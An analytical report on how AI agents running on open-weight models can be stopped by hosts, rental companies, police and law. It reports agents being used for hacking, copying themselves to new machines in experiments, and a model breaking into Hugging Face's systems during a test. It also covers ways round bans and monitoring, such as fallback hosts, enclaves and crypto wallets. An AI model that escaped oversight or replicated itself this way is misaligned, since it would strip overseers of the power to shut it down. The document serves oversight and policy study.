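A ban by one host matters more when few others offer the model. Only Moonshot could supply Kimi K3.1 Pro during the twelve days between its launch and the publication of its weights. The largest models need expensive hardware, so fewer hosts are likely to offer them even after their weights are published.

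A ban also takes effect immediately, so it can interrupt an attack in progress even if the operator recovers quickly. An operator who isn't watching may not discover the ban for days, and the programmer's agent would be idle for that time unless she had set up a fallback.

### The DeepSeek and Hermes Agent campaign

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a hacking campaign that combined an automated agent with manual attacks. The attacker, a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai who used the names knaithe and KnYuan, gave the agent orders through the messaging service Telegram. The agent was Hermes Agent running on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but the attacker used DeepSeek's own API.

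Unit 42 found the operation because the agent made a mistake. In response to a Telegram command, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home folder instead of a separate folder. This put the attacker's API keys, target lists, attack scripts and session records on the open internet.

Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the attacker after the initial task in a session from 7 May 2026. The agent first looked for servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84. One ran a vulnerable version, but its settings prevented the attack. The agent concluded that Langflow was not worth more effort, compared ten kinds of software by how many targets each offered, and read about recently published vulnerabilities.

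The agent settled on n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks. A search engine for internet-connected devices listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100 of them and probed roughly 40. Three of those ran vulnerable versions, but the attack also needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, and the agent found none on them. It then scanned more than 50 other servers, also without success, and the session record ends there.

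The automated attacks did not fully compromise any target. The confirmed break-ins came from separate work that the attacker did by hand, with conventional scanning tools. The attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on eleven servers that host programming notebooks. A government body in Malaysia came under attack for several days. Across both methods, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, "Overall, they weren't very successful."

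Unit 42 nevertheless considers the agent to have come close to succeeding, since only the targets' settings stopped it. That may be true of each server, but the agent was looking for servers with weaker settings and found none. The session is better evidence that an agent can choose and change targets without help than that this one nearly broke in.

The attacker had also set up OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Claude Code, running both through a third-party proxy that made them harder to trace. Unit 42 found records of only connection tests and similar checks with Claude Code, and it recovered no Codex conversations. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After repeated requests of this kind, its safety systems flagged and disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign, before Unit 42 shared its findings.

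Unit 42 thinks controls like these probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek. That is plausible, but the attacker may also have preferred it because it was cheap and easy to reach from China.

Although the agent ran on an open-weight model, DeepSeek could have stopped it by cancelling the attacker's key, because every decision the agent made passed through DeepSeek's servers under that key. Unit 42 does not report that DeepSeek did so. A ban would probably not have stopped the attacker for long. Another coding tool on the same machine already had Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models configured through Alibaba's cloud service, and independent hosts also sell access to DeepSeek's models.

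### What shared bans and identity checks would change

If hosts shared their bans, a customer who lost one account could lose access to the same model at every participating company. The hosts would need a reliable way to recognise people. Email addresses are free, so a list of banned addresses would stop only careless operators. If hosts checked identity documents, a banned operator would need another person's papers for each new account, and finding them takes money and time.

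Some criminals would still get access with faked identities or stolen keys, as they already do elsewhere. Shared bans would therefore work best against people with moderate skill and little money, who can now replace a banned account for $5.

Almost every host would also have to take part for the checks to work. If 55 of 60 hosts refused a banned customer, the customer could still use the other five, and those five would gain the business the others turned away. A government could require checks from hosts in its own country, but hosts abroad can also get the weights. Routers could help, because a check at one router covers all the hosts behind it, though only for customers who use that router.

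Identity checks also don't show what an agent is doing. A host that stores no prompts may know who its customer is and still have no reason to ban them. To detect abuse, it would need better checks on requests as they arrive, some stored data, or a system like the one OpenAI was testing. Millions of honest customers would have to hand over documents or accept more monitoring so that hosts could find a small number of abusers.

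If nearly all hosts shared bans, a banned operator would have to run the model without a host. Few individuals could do that with the largest models, so shared bans would limit access most for the strongest open-weight models.

### Decentralised networks and sealed hardware

Some networks try to operate without a central company that could enforce such checks. They pay many separate computer owners to run models and settle the payments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can buy inference from these networks without an ordinary customer account. If one owner refuses the work, another can take it.

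A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't normally read. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that create their own keys inside an enclave, so that even the person who set up an agent can't extract its keys or sign in its place. A host that runs the model in an enclave can't read the prompts either, so it loses the evidence it might base a ban on, though it can still switch the machine off.

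Hu and Rong argue in *Sovereign Agents* (2026) that these arrangements also spread responsibility among designers, hardware suppliers, network members and investors, until nobody is clearly responsible for the agent. The extent of this depends on how hard each part of the system is to interrupt. An agent that keeps its keys in an enclave but runs its model on OpenRouter still depends on an ordinary provider.

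*Agent Inheritance Protocol* is a work of speculative design, with a fictional technical standard dated 2035, but it also describes a real project, Spore.fun, which launched in 2024 and runs agents in enclaves. The agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, and they issue digital tokens to pay their costs.

Decentralised networks probably handle only a small share of all inference, though reliable figures are hard to find. A model the size of Kimi K3 has to be split across many processors that exchange data for every token. This exchange works well inside a data centre but is slow between strangers' computers. For most buyers, an ordinary host is faster and easier to use.

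## Withdrawing a model and stopping its running copies

Switching off an AI agent can mean withdrawing its model, closing the account it uses or ending the process that runs it. The company behind a proprietary hosted model can withdraw it and close every account that uses it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, stopping all the copies requires many companies and owners to cooperate, and some of them may be impossible to find.

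### Withdrawal, account closure and shutdown

The table shows what each act does to an agent in four common set-ups.

| Act | Proprietary hosted model | Open-weight model at an inference host | Open-weight model on rented hardware | Open-weight model on the operator's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the model | The developer retires it and every customer loses it | The host drops it; other hosts can go on selling it | The developer deletes the download page; the copy keeps working | The same |
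| Closing an account | The customer loses the model | The customer loses the model at that host | The rental company takes back the server | No model account exists; the agent can still lose its email and other services |
| Ending a running process | The company stops inference; the owner stops the harness | The host stops inference; the owner stops the harness | The owner or the rental company stops the server | The owner stops it, or someone takes away the machine or its power |

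Developers usually warn customers before withdrawing a hosted model. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues ways of controlling models already in use, reports that OpenAI announces retirements by email and on its website, with varying notice periods. In an emergency a developer can skip the notice, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An open-weight model on rented hardware or the programmer's office machine is already on disk, and the runtime loads it without contacting the developer.

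Closing an account affects one customer. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic can slow, suspend or end an organisation's access for breaking its rules, but in May 2026 it had not published all its criteria or described how to appeal. A company that rents out servers can do more, because an agent's harness and memory files may be on the same server as the model. If the programmer rented such a server and had no backup, she could lose everything the agent had learned about her clients if the company closed her account.

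Ending a process can take several steps, because the harness and the model usually run as separate programs. If a host stops inference, the harness on the programmer's desktop still starts a turn every hour, and every turn fails. Ordinary scripts that the agent scheduled earlier keep running because they don't need the model. The programmer also has to turn off the harness's automatic restart on her own machine.

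### Taking weights down after release

A developer can delete a model's download page, but this stops downloads from that page only. If the developer changes the licence, the new terms generally cover later releases, while people who received the files under a permissive licence keep their rights. Publishing a safer version helps only if users install it.

Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, a speech model that can generate 90 minutes of conversation between four voices, on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later it removed the code because people were using the model in ways it had not intended, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). It also deleted the page for a larger version, but a user had uploaded a complete copy the day before. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* still offers those weights, a 17.6-gigabyte download, with working code that volunteers restored. Microsoft had released everything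 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute the files.

AEmotion Studio adds that Microsoft's safeguards, including a log of requests, are built into the weights and remain in the studio's copy. That can't be true of the log, because Microsoft doesn't receive the requests when someone runs the weights at home.

In an earlier case, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM 2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. An agent model would be just as hard to recall once people had copied it.

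Microsoft's image model Mage-Flow also disappeared from Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg offers an unaltered copy saved around 30 July and promises to delete it if a rights holder asks. Microsoft could ask for that copy to be deleted, but this would not remove the copies people have already downloaded from the page.

Larger files give a developer slightly more time. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can download the 17.6-gigabyte speech model in under 25 minutes, but would need about 31 hours for the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3. A developer that noticed a serious problem within a few hours might stop most home users from getting a very large model. By then, anyone with a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second could already have downloaded all of Kimi K3, which would take about 19 minutes.

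The sites that distribute models can also take them down. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had stripped of refusals and advertised for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that another version of GLM-5.3 by the same uploader was still available in November. It also lacked refusals but had a less explicit name. Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed for breaking into systems, and the company did not explain why it had removed only one of the two. In July the site offered more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

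Removing these pages mainly hinders casual users, who couldn't strip out the refusals themselves.

### Who can still stop a self-hosted agent

When nobody can withdraw the model, companies and authorities can still take away other things the agent needs. The times in this table are rough estimates, counted from when someone has found the agent and gathered enough evidence to act.

| Action | Who can take it | What they usually need | Likely time |
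|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a rented server | Cloud or GPU rental company | The server's address, and a breach of the terms or a court order | Hours to days |
| Disconnect the machine | Internet provider | The network address and the exact time of use, and a breach of the terms or a court order | Days to weeks |
| Suspend a domain name | The company that registered it, or the registry that runs the ending, such as .com | The name, and a breach of the terms or a court order | Hours to weeks |
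| Freeze money | Bank, payment company or cryptocurrency exchange | The account, and suspected fraud, a court order or sanctions | Hours to weeks |
| Revoke credentials | Any service the agent logs in to | The agent's account or key, and the service's own rules | Minutes to days |
| Seize the machine | Police | A physical address and a warrant | Weeks to months |

Companies that rent out servers are in the best position to stop a running copy, because their contracts generally let them switch off a server after a complaint about attacks or spam. But they may not notice an agent that only reads email and edits files, because its traffic looks much like any other customer's.

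Internet providers can tell which customer was using an IP address at a given time if they still have the records. The victim of an attack usually has to go to court to get the customer's name. Providers hesitate to disconnect a household because everyone there would lose the connection, so they often send a warning first.

Domain names and payments matter only to some agents. A scam agent needs a website that victims can visit, but the programmer's agent doesn't need one. An agent on its owner's hardware may have no bills in its own name. If an agent keeps cryptocurrency in a wallet it controls, no company can freeze the wallet, though an exchange can refuse to convert the coins into ordinary money.

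A victim's quickest remedy is often to shut the agent out of their own systems. One of the programmer's clients could cancel the agent's access to the client's code within minutes, without knowing who owned the agent or where it ran. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial product for this, Agent Kill Switch, from the Salesforce company MuleSoft. It can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can apply only to services that check credentials through the product. An agent with a stolen password for some other service could still log in there.

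Seizing the hardware stops inference and the harness and removes the stored memory at the same time, but police have to find the building first. If it is in another country, they need help from the authorities there, which can take many months. The owner may also have a backup somewhere else.

Some proposals would make agents easier to trace before anything goes wrong. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms strictly check customers' identities or require proof that they are human. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. The licence issuer could then stop a machine without finding it. The think tank says existing versions of this technology would need to be harder to get around, and the countries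 with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Chips already sold without the mechanism would still work.

### How botnets survived their takedowns

No authority has had to remove a large population of self-hosted AI agents. The closest precedent is the effort to take down botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected with malware and control remotely. Botnets, like self-hosted agents, run on machines that belong to many owners in many countries.

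In October 2020, a US court let Microsoft act against servers that controlled a botnet called TrickBot. Microsoft had argued in part that the criminals misused its copyrighted code. The company and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they had first identified. The criminals then tried to bring 59 more into use, and Microsoft disabled all but one of those. Within about a week, Microsoft and its partners had shut down 120 of the 128 servers, or 94%, but TrickBot was infecting computers again in the following months.

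Police in several countries took over the servers of another botnet, Emotet, in January 2021. The US Justice Department said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers. Police used Emotet's own update system to send those computers a file that removed the malware in April. In November, criminals began rebuilding Emotet by installing it on computers already infected with TrickBot.

The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. It redirected traffic from more than 700,000 infected computers to servers it controlled, which sent them a command to uninstall the malware. The FBI announced no arrests at the time, and Microsoft saw new emails spreading Qakbot less than four months later.

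Both removals worked because each infected computer regularly contacted its controllers for instructions and would accept a program from them. An agent with a local model makes its own decisions and may never contact a controller, in which case police would have no central server to take over. If a court allowed it, they might still reach the agents through a flaw in the harness or an update service that many agents trust.

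GameOver Zeus is a better comparison in this respect, because its infected computers passed instructions to one another instead of relying on a single server. The FBI estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million machines. In June 2014, the FBI and its partners disrupted it by feeding the computers false information about their neighbours, but a new version of the malware appeared the next month. This attack would also not work on agents that never communicate with each other.

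Removing malware from home computers can take years even when nobody is trying to keep it there. In 2009, defenders took control of the domain names that the Conficker worm used, and its creators abandoned it. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected. Most of the owners had probably never noticed.

In some ways agents are easier to stop than botnets. Even a small model uses gigabytes of memory and a lot of processing power, while malware can fit in a few megabytes, so someone whose computer is running an agent without their consent has a better chance of noticing it. Many agents also have a known owner who wants to obey the law and will turn them off when asked. An owner who refuses is a harder problem, because no botnet takedown relied on persuading people to delete something they wanted.

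### An illustration with 1,000 copies

Suppose 1,000 copies of a harmful agent are running on their own local models, on the same mix of networks as the exposed Ollama servers that SentinelLABS and Censys surveyed. SentinelLABS found that 32% of those servers were on the largest cloud companies' networks, 32% were on telephone, cable and home networks, and 16% had no label. The remaining 20% were on other networks, such as those of small hosting companies and universities.

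The example assumes that the large cloud companies find and stop every copy on their servers, and that smaller hosts and other organisations stop half of theirs. It also assumes that internet providers then warn every home user, and that a quarter of these users turn the agent off.

| Network | Copies at the start | After the large clouds act | After the smaller hosts act | After the home users respond |
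|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clouds | 320 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Telecom and home networks | 320 | 320 | 320 | 240 |
| Other labelled networks | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| No label | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 680 | 580 | 500 |

If the large cloud companies shut down every copy on their servers, 68% of all copies would still be running. If they found only 90% of the copies on their servers, 712 of the 1,000 copies would remain. Half the agents would still be running after all three steps.

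These figures are only illustrative. Only the starting shares come from measurements, and they describe exposed servers, not agents. Servers that stay online for months are more often rented, so cloud companies might reach a larger share of persistent agents. Hidden agents might run mostly on home machines, which would make the result worse. The example also assumes that no copy starts another one.

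SentinelLABS argues that the usual means of control often do not exist for homes and small server companies. This is true of many homes, but a small company can switch off its own servers just as a large one can. The difficulty is finding someone there who will answer a complaint, and doing so at hundreds of companies.

Researchers have considered much more drastic measures for the copies that remain. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running a dangerous model if it can run on hardware nobody monitors. Authorities might contain weights that had reached only a small group, but verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. The paper cites a report from RAND, a US research organisation, that examined shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.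 *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* mentions switching off parts of the electricity grid, and says it is unclear whether anything would stop a system that had spread across personal computers.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses another RAND idea, an AI that hunts down rogue agents on the systems they have entered. This AI would probably have to operate with as few limits as its target, so it could become a second problem. The paper also warns that an agent might stay hidden while the network was down and resume when people restored it. Replacing all the affected equipment would give almost complete confidence that the agent was gone, but according to the paper, governments would probably consider this only after damage close to the end of civilisation. None of these measures would make sense against an agent that sends spam or runs a scam.

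### The AI Kill Switch Act

A proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government a formal power to order shutdowns. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites this break-in and the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the government had to rely on an export law.

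The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to an organisation that operates an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and offers it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or a similar mechanism. The organisation must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' income. Offering a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. The sponsors describe these organisations as developers, but the text would also cover a company that hosted someone else's model and met the conditions.

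Under the bill, a covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would have to consider also requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure.

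**What would trigger an order.** The department could issue an emergency order after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
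- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer and operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Some of these involve no damage, so the department could act early. But the incident must already have happened, and outside structured testing. This might exclude both of the sponsors' examples. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that a test ends when a model escapes from it, but a court would have to decide. The list also does not clearly include getting around a model's safeguards, which was the government's concern with Fable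 5.

After receiving an order, the company would have to carry it out, keep the model's weights and records, tell users as far as practicable how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the department didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Separately, companies would have to report any covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

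A company that broke the law could owe penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. It would owe nothing for minor violations it corrected within 30 days.

The bill does not specify whether a shutdown has to include copies that other people have downloaded. It requires a company to be able to stop inference of its own covered technology, which most naturally means the service it runs. Under that reading, if Moonshot met the bill's thresholds, it could comply by switching off its servers, and downloaded copies of Kimi K3 would continue to work. If "shut down such technology" meant every copy, no company could comply after publishing its weights. The bill would then in effect prohibit covered companies from releasing weights, and a ban that important would probably have its own clause.

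A developer that published weights without hosting the model would probably fall outside the bill, unless a download counted as a "similar mechanism". The programmer probably would too, since she doesn't sell access to her model or earn $500 million from it. The bill could cover an inference host, but many hosts spread their income across dozens of models, and few are likely to earn that much from one. Some open models may also have cost too little to develop for the bill to cover them. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the main training run for DeepSeek V3 at less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

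When the department updates the definitions each year, it must consider how companies make their model weights available. It could then expand the definitions to cover developers that publish weights. Those developers would still have no technical means to stop a downloaded copy, so a rule for them would have to apply before release.

The bill has not become law. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu had just won election as chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in early January 2027. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

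### The shutdown clause in California's SB 1047

California's legislature had passed a shutdown requirement two years earlier in SB 1047, a safety bill for the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed.

SB 1047 was clearer about downloaded copies. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, as well as the model and all its derivatives "controlled by a developer". The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a full shutdown would have to stop copies on the developer's own servers but not a copy on a stranger's computer, which the developer didn't control.

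SB 1047 also required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or operate models. A cluster operator could have used this ability to stop a downloaded model running on rented hardware, without involving the model's developer. The AI Kill Switch Act places no such duty on companies that only rent out machines.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of shutdown rules for agents, considers the AI Kill Switch Act closer to the practical problem than SB 1047, because it separates stopping inference from ending access and shutting down the whole system. But it also finds that none of the rules it compares mentions the servers an agent runs on, their processors or their power supply. Export controls govern who can acquire advanced chips, but not what an owner does with them afterwards.

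The cluster clause in SB 1047 would have filled only a small part of that gap. It would have applied only to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes tens of thousands of advanced processors, and only when a customer used enough of those processors to train a covered model. The programmer could have run her agent on a single rented server, far below that threshold.

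## Money, hardware and self-copying without a provider

An agent running on downloaded weights can continue after its operator dies or loses interest, but its electricity must still be paid for and its hardware will eventually fail. To last much longer, the agent would need an income and a way to copy itself to another machine. Researchers have mostly studied these two abilities separately, and agents have done far better at copying themselves than at earning money.

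### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that can plan and act through digital interfaces without continuing human help. Such an agent has four properties:

- it carries out tasks without real-time human oversight;
- it obtains and spends enough money or computing power to run without a fixed sponsor;
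- it can move or copy itself between infrastructures, which makes it hard for any one company or person to shut down;
- it changes its strategies or tools when conditions change.

An agent can run without a model provider and still not be self-sovereign. The programmer's office agent runs on its own copy of a model, but it has no income and only one machine. An agent that bought inference from OpenRouter with cryptocurrency it had earned might come closer to meeting the definition, even though OpenRouter could cut it off.

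Qu and colleagues describe three mechanisms that would produce these properties. The agent sells work online and collects payment in a cryptocurrency wallet. It spends any surplus on servers, where it starts copies of itself. It also tests changes to its own instructions and code, and reverses those that make things worse. An agent with only the first mechanism can cover its costs but still stops when the rental company closes its one server, however much money it has.

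The developer could keep a financial interest in the copies. If the copies all share one wallet with the developer, the developer can stop them by withdrawing the money. The copies could also have separate wallets and either pay the developer part of their surplus or keep it all. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. They consider only agents whose developers set the overall goal, such as making money, so even an agent that nobody still controlled would be pursuing a goal that a person chose.

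They also concede that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. There is little evidence that agents can support themselves for long, and few tests measure both an agent's earnings and its spending. Small errors accumulate over long jobs, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions may lose abilities. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time. That makes a self-funding agent possible in principle, but one with irregular income would also need savings to pay its costs in weeks when it earns nothing.

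### The weekly accounts of one agent

An agent breaks even when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C

Hardware is usually the largest cost for an agent with its own copy of a model. A Palisade Research study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), puts the rent for one A100, a data-centre graphics card, at $1 to $2 an hour, and for two of the newer H100 cards at $5 to $8 an hour. Figures from the writer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026), imply a lower market price of about $1.90 an hour for one H100.

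The table applies these prices to an agent that runs around the clock, 168 hours a week, and adds an assumed $10 a week for storage, transaction fees and other services.

| Model and hardware | Rent per hour | Total per week |
|---|---|---|
| A 27-billion-parameter model on one A100 | $1 to $2 | $178 to $346 |
| A 122-billion-parameter model on two H100s | $5 to $8 | $850 to $1,354 |
| Kimi K3 on eighteen H100s, at Patel's price | About $34 | About $5,760 |

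The clearest earnings figure in Qu and colleagues' paper is about $200 in one week, from an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts. The agent's builder reported the figure on LinkedIn. At the lowest rent in the table, that income would leave $22 after rent. At $2 an hour, the agent would lose $146 a week, and it would lose far more running one of the larger models. One good week also doesn't show that the income would continue, since the platform could change its payment rules or ban the account.

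Better-paid work has been harder for agents. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as game development and architecture, the agent Manus completed 2.5% to a professional standard. That result dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better. Some agents with their own wallets have made money from cryptocurrency, but Qu and colleagues point out that most of these agents depend on issuing joke tokens called meme coins.

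Competition makes the problem worse. Anyone can download the model an ownerless agent runs on, so the agent has to sell the same work as companies that also have staff, bank accounts and access to better hosted models. More capable models might not help much either, because the agent's hardware rent could rise along with its possible earnings. Patel argues that if one H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, fifteen times its current price.

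An agent can save money by giving up some independence and buying model time from a host. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour to run the MiniMax M2.5 model in some configurations. At that rate, an agent that worked five minutes in every hour would pay for 14 hours a week, or $14, compared with at least $168 to rent a whole card for the week.

Running an agent costs much less if someone has already bought the hardware. A desktop machine drawing 400 watts uses about 67 kilowatt-hours a week, which costs around $11 at 17 cents each. An agent on that machine could cover the bill with a small fraction of the blog income, if the electricity company accepted payment from it. It could not replace a broken graphics card by itself, but it might pay a person to do so. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks.

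An agent that runs on stolen hardware doesn't have to pay for it, so several experiments have tested whether an agent can break into another machine and install a working copy of itself there.

### The first tests of self-copying

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University ran some of the first complete tests of self-copying. One agent, based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. Pan's group found that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. The tests showed that a fairly small model could install a copy of itself, but the agents already had access to the target machine and didn't have to find it, pay for it or break into it.

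RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark, covers more of the process but tests each part separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided replication into getting resources, copying weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new hardware, and staying there for long periods. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and concluded that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

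UK AISI, the government institute that ran the benchmark, says a model that fails some of these tasks probably can't replicate on its own, and even one that passes them all might fail to combine them. Models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for instance through cloud companies' websites. They had more trouble installing copies and keeping them running.

### Palisade's test of the whole process

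In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported an experiment in which they told an agent, in a single prompt, to break into another machine and install a complete working copy of the model and harness there. Nobody helped the agent after that. The target machine had enough graphics memory to run a model, and it hosted a web application with a weakness that the researchers had planted. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

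The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to theirs, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B that the researchers had provided.

| Model running the agent | All runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
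| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Counting refusals as failures, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 7% of runs. But its refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers worded the task, and anyone with the weights can train them away. The samples are also small, so the smaller Qwen3.6-27B may not be better than Qwen3.5-122B. With refusals excluded, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates overlap, at roughly 22 to 47% for Qwen3.6-27B and 10 to 33% for Qwen3.5-122B.

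Many agents broke in but failed to finish the copy. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs and produced a working copy in 9. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after break-in to agents reaching their conversation length limit or to file transfers timing out. The researchers used general-purpose harnesses, and a harness designed for this task might avoid some of these failures.

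Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6 of 37, and Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, succeeded in 29 of 36. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B produced four working copies, while its predecessor of the same size produced none.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They restarted Qwen3.5-122B from its successful copies and gave it new targets. It succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. If the three steps were independent, an agent with one attempt at each would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. An agent that could retry after a failure would succeed more often.

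One chain completed all three steps without human help. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to rented machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy passed on the original prompt and started the next attack. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment. One success shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

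These agents had far easier conditions than they would find on the internet. The researchers told them to copy themselves and gave them the target's address. Each application had a single, easily exploited weakness and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. There were no firewalls, intrusion detection systems or defenders. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics cards, but they did not test this.

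A month later, *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about detecting AI systems that escape control, still stated that agents could not replicate fully autonomously with public techniques. The two papers are compatible if replicating "fully autonomously" includes choosing to replicate and finding the machines.

### Whether large models are too conspicuous

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B in the Palisade test took up about 119 gigabytes, far more than ordinary malware. Security experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them thought it was currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, because it needs so much hardware. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) also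 expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

If 119 gigabytes arrived overnight, it would look very strange at a dental practice but ordinary at a company that trains or hosts models. Such companies also have most of the suitable graphics cards, so the objection that someone would notice the transfer is strongest for the machines least useful to an agent.

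Smaller models weaken the objection further. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine) that uses an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to fit on one graphics card. They released it fifteen times in an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. After seven days, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, with up to seven generations of copies. The worm used no commercial AI service, so no provider could have stopped it by closing an account, and its operator would have paid nothing for the extra machines.

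Most machines on an ordinary network can't run such a model. When Guan and colleagues' worm reached a small device, it sent its requests to a copy of the model on a machine with a graphics card. If defenders found and disconnected all the machines with graphics cards, the remaining copies of the worm would be unable to plan attacks, but each new machine with a graphics card that the worm reached would give them another place to run the model.

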